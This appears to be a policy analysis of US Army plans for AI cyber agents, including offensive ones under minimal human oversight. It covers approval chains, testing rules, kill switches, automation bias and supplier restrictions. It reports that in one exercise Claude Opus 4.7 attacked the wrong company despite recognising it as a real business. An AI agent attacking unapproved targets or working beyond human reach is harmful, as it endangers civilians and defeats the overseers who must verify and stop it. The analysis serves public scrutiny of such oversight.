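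Eubank's statements are consistent with the ECHOTRIBBLE documents because he was describing present practice and the documents describe a future tool. But in DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), he also said the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". An earlier roadmap, described in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, set 2033 as the date for semi-autonomous agents.

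A second defensive project, Griffin, is at the buying stage. It would let agents respond to intrusions, for example by temporarily blocking traffic or patching a flaw. The Army's requirements include adjustable confidence thresholds, a full audit trail, a kill switch that works within seconds and an undo function, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*.

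| Programme | Main purpose | Stage in October 2026 | Human role described publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force Lexington | Agents for many cyber jobs, chiefly searching the military's own networks for intruders | In use | People check the work, and a board decides what may go unsupervised |
| Project Griffin | Automatic defence of Army networks | Two awards due | Administrators set thresholds and can stop or undo actions |
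| ECHOTRIBBLE | Attack | One bid chosen, contract to follow | "Minimal human oversight" |

The Army's experience with defensive agents will only partly prepare it for using agents in attacks. On its own network, the Army owns the machines, knows what most of them do and can usually restore one that an agent has wrongly blocked. On an enemy's network it may have none of these advantages. Eubank said in October that no agent had strayed, which is encouraging, but those agents worked inside what the general called a "tight framework".

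### Who approves an American cyber attack

US doctrine treats a cyber attack as a form of "fires", the military term for the use of weapons to create an effect. Joint Publication 3-12, the armed forces' doctrine for cyberspace operations, requires a coordinated military order for an offensive mission, with careful attention to its scope and the rules of engagement. NSPM-13, a classified presidential memorandum from 2018, made it easier for the Secretary of Defense to approve operations without agreement from other departments. It is not public how far down the chain of command that authority now extends.

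Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, may use cyber tools under their own authority or that of the head of US Cyber Command. A lieutenant who starts an agent therefore needs an order from higher up. But the order might not name each server, which matters most for verification.

Cyber Command sees no need for special AI rules on civilian harm. Its chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, told Axios (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026) that existing military rules cover the risk. He said planners who train a model to hack a whole country "know going in about hospitals, schools and so on" and then test that the model does what they intended. This is plausible for a hospital's own network but less convincing for a clinic that runs its appointments on a rented server, because a list of hospitals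 would not contain that server.

French doctrine, made public in 2019, places offensive cyber operations under the authority of the president and the chief of the defence staff. Britain's National Cyber Force said in a 2023 document that it operates under ministerial authority and aims to be accountable, precise and calibrated. Both documents predate agents that could run most of an operation, so they do not settle what either country would let an agent decide.

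### The 2026 rules on testing

The most specific American rules for a tool like ECHOTRIBBLE are in the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 15 July. It covers any code that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect, and explicitly includes AI.

Before finalising a test plan, the responsible organisation must assess hazards, including possible interactions with critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems. The standard subjects of evaluation include collateral damage, which the instruction defines as unintended harm or disruption to systems, people or organisations other than the target. This definition is broader than civilian harm under IHL. Evaluators must also record the conditions in which a tool would fail, and continue to evaluate it while it is in use.

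When the tool or the target's surroundings change, developers and testers recommend whether to repeat the tests, and a designated lead organisation decides. This procedure is sensible for a language model if the people making the recommendation understand how much a small change can alter the model's behaviour. Eubank says that the command's agents retrain after mistakes, so the question of retesting could arise often.

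The instruction has two gaps. First, it does not cover unmodified, publicly available software. An Army team could therefore argue that a freely downloadable model needs no test of its own, although the program that turns the model into an attack agent would still need one. Second, a combatant commander may waive some, but not all, of the tests in an emergency. The template for waivers under Cyber Command's authority lets a commander ask for an unlimited period, even though the waivers are meant for emergencies. Somebody must still complete the waived tests later and report any unintended consequences, but the agent may have been in use for months by then.

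### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service.

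Some of its requirements would suit an offensive cyber agent well. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request further operator input. Operators also need clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions off.

But the 2023 directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An Army agent that picked its own target servers would therefore not need the senior approvals normally required for a drone that picked its own targets. The agent would still be subject to the law of war, the testing instruction and ordinary orders, but not to the only public policy on when a weapon must stop and seek human approval.

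On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The exclusion is certain only for the 2023 text, because an update could have narrowed or removed it.

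CSIS argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. It is mainly concerned with drones and other physical weapons, but its reasoning applies at least as well to software-only agents. To cover those agents, the Pentagon would have to change its definition and also delete the line that excludes cyberspace.

### Approving actions, targets or missions

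Officials use "human in the loop" for several arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* uses it for weapons that engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. At Army Cyber Command, according to Ceder, the AI teams check in with their human colleagues daily. An agent can take thousands of steps between daily check-ins, so readers can tell little from the phrase alone about what a person has approved.

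| What a person approves | What the person can verify | How fast the person must act | Whether suspension remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | The next step, and its target if the agent supplies the evidence | At the agent's pace, or the agent waits | Yes, before every step |
| Each target | Who uses the system and who depends on it | Minutes to days, while the agent searches elsewhere | Yes before approval. Afterwards, only through a connection or a built-in stop |
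| A whole mission, with supervision | The aim, the area and the limits, but not targets the agent has yet to find | Before the harm becomes irreversible | Only if the supervisor notices the problem and can reach the agent |

Having an officer approve each action gives the most control but quickly becomes impractical. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 steps before it turned to the wrong company. At 30 seconds per step, approving them would have taken about 15 hours. Most would have been harmless technical commands, and an officer who had already approved more than a thousand might not check the next one carefully. This kind of approval is better reserved for steps that delete or interrupt something.

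Having an officer approve each target fits the verification duty best, because the officer has to establish who uses the system and for what, as the law requires. Checking 40 servers for half an hour each would take one officer 20 hours, or four officers five hours each, and the agent can keep searching in the meantime. Each approval will go out of date, so it needs an expiry date like the one in a signed target record.

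Under mission approval, the supervisor can prevent irreversible harm only by noticing a problem, deciding what to do and getting an order to the agent before the agent does the harm. If these steps take one minute, three minutes and one minute, the supervisor needs five minutes in total, the time NotPetya took to infect 20,000 of Merck's computers. Planners can improve the supervisor's chances by making the agent pause before any irreversible action, or by allowing only effects they can undo.

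ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements rule out some of these arrangements. An agent on a machine with no outside connection can't send an officer its evidence or receive an order to stop. Where contact is possible, each report increases the risk that the enemy will notice the agent, so closer supervision makes it harder to keep the agent secret. For such a mission, people would have to verify named targets before release, and the agent would have to stop by itself when the facts no longer matched what they had verified or its time ran out. Every copy it made would need the same limits.

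The agent's self-deletion prevents later harm and makes it harder for others to reuse the code, as Clarke worried they would with Stuxnet. But if the agent's log disappears too, investigators may never learn why it chose a clinic.

### How often people catch a machine's mistake

People tend to accept a machine's output even when they could check it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by having students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right.

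When the aid failed to point out an event, students who relied on it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with no aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although other instruments showed the mistake.

The first result is relevant to supervising a mission, where the officer has to notice something the agent has not reported, and the second is relevant to approving targets. If an agent proposed 1,000 targets and 10 were wrong, officers who behaved like these students would approve six or seven of the wrong ones.

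Laboratory experiments on students are a rough guide to how officers would decide about an attack. Training may help officers avoid over-relying on AI, but it may not if it gives them only a little knowledge. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

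Workload makes the problem worse. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or roughly 125 working days. Even if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the officer would need more than 12 working days to check two days of the agent's output. An officer with less time than that will have to check only a sample or trust the work unchecked.

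As one remedy, the officer could review the raw evidence and record a conclusion before seeing the agent's. This is slower, but the officer forms a separate judgment instead of just approving the agent's. The agent would also have to send back its evidence, which is hard to combine with minimal reporting.

### What suppliers may know and restrict

Axios reported in *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among the participants in an Army exercise on defending against AI-driven attacks. Amazon Web Services is also listed among the 29 organisations at the ECHOTRIBBLE event in June. Attending doesn't show that a company bid, and no public record names the model the agent would use.

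The model's developer may never find out that it was used in an attack. Cyber Command is building systems that let operators switch between models from any vendor, and Novotny said these could include an open-source model made in China. Eubank said that Task Force Lexington had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot see who runs the model or what it attacks.

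A developer that does have a contract now has less power to object. NSPM-11 bars a company from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) adds that the memorandum orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

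A government can reasonably object to a company switching off a tool during an operation, since that could endanger people. But the company may be the first to discover that its model confuses clinics with headquarters. If it can't withdraw the model, it should at least have a quick way to warn the units that use it, and those units should have to suspend the affected version until someone has retested it.

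IHL does not require a company to approve each attack, but a contract would not excuse staff who knowingly helped with an unlawful one. The Army needs suppliers to provide details of their testing along with the finished model. The testing instruction lists the use of outside products beyond their original scope or test evidence as a matter for retesting rules, and testers cannot apply such a rule without knowing what the supplier tested.

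### The argument over faster delegation

The Army's main argument for agents is speed. Wayne Sok, who manages its purchases of defensive cyber tools, said that the Army now responds to threats at human speed and needs to respond "at the machine speed". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that failing to answer adversaries' use of AI would leave the Army at a disadvantage. He described an exercise in which an enemy launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. After the exercises with industry, Eubank told Breaking Defense that the command's biggest lesson was that it needs to determine how much risk to accept from agents.

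This is a strong argument for defence, where the intruder sets the pace. If the agent wrongly blocks a supply clerk's account, someone can unblock it in the morning. The argument is weaker for an attack, because the planners usually choose the moment and a mistake falls on people outside the Army. The better military argument for an offensive agent is that it can work where no operator can reach it, but that is also where it is hardest to suspend.

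Critics also worry about the systems an agent would pass through before reaching its target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, told The Intercept that an enemy might have placed its control systems inside an American water utility, and that the agent might take the utility down on its way through. This is a good objection to approving only the final target, since the duty of constant care also covers the machines in between.

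David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called a mandate to "neutralize threats" incredibly dangerous for systems with today's known faults. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said that current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that soldiers use to recognize when an action is a bad idea. The 2026 tests support Krueger's worry more clearly than Marcellino's diagnosis. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 usually identified its target as a real business, yet it had attacked anyway, so a better-informed model would not necessarily have stopped.

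A week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning of the risks of rapidly revising Directive 3000.09. He also asked about safeguards if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use human judgement. As long as the directive excludes cyber capabilities, even a version that met all of Gallego's concerns would not cover ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army could still apply the directive's most useful rule voluntarily, by requiring in the contract that an agent stop or ask if it cannot complete its attack within the approved limits.
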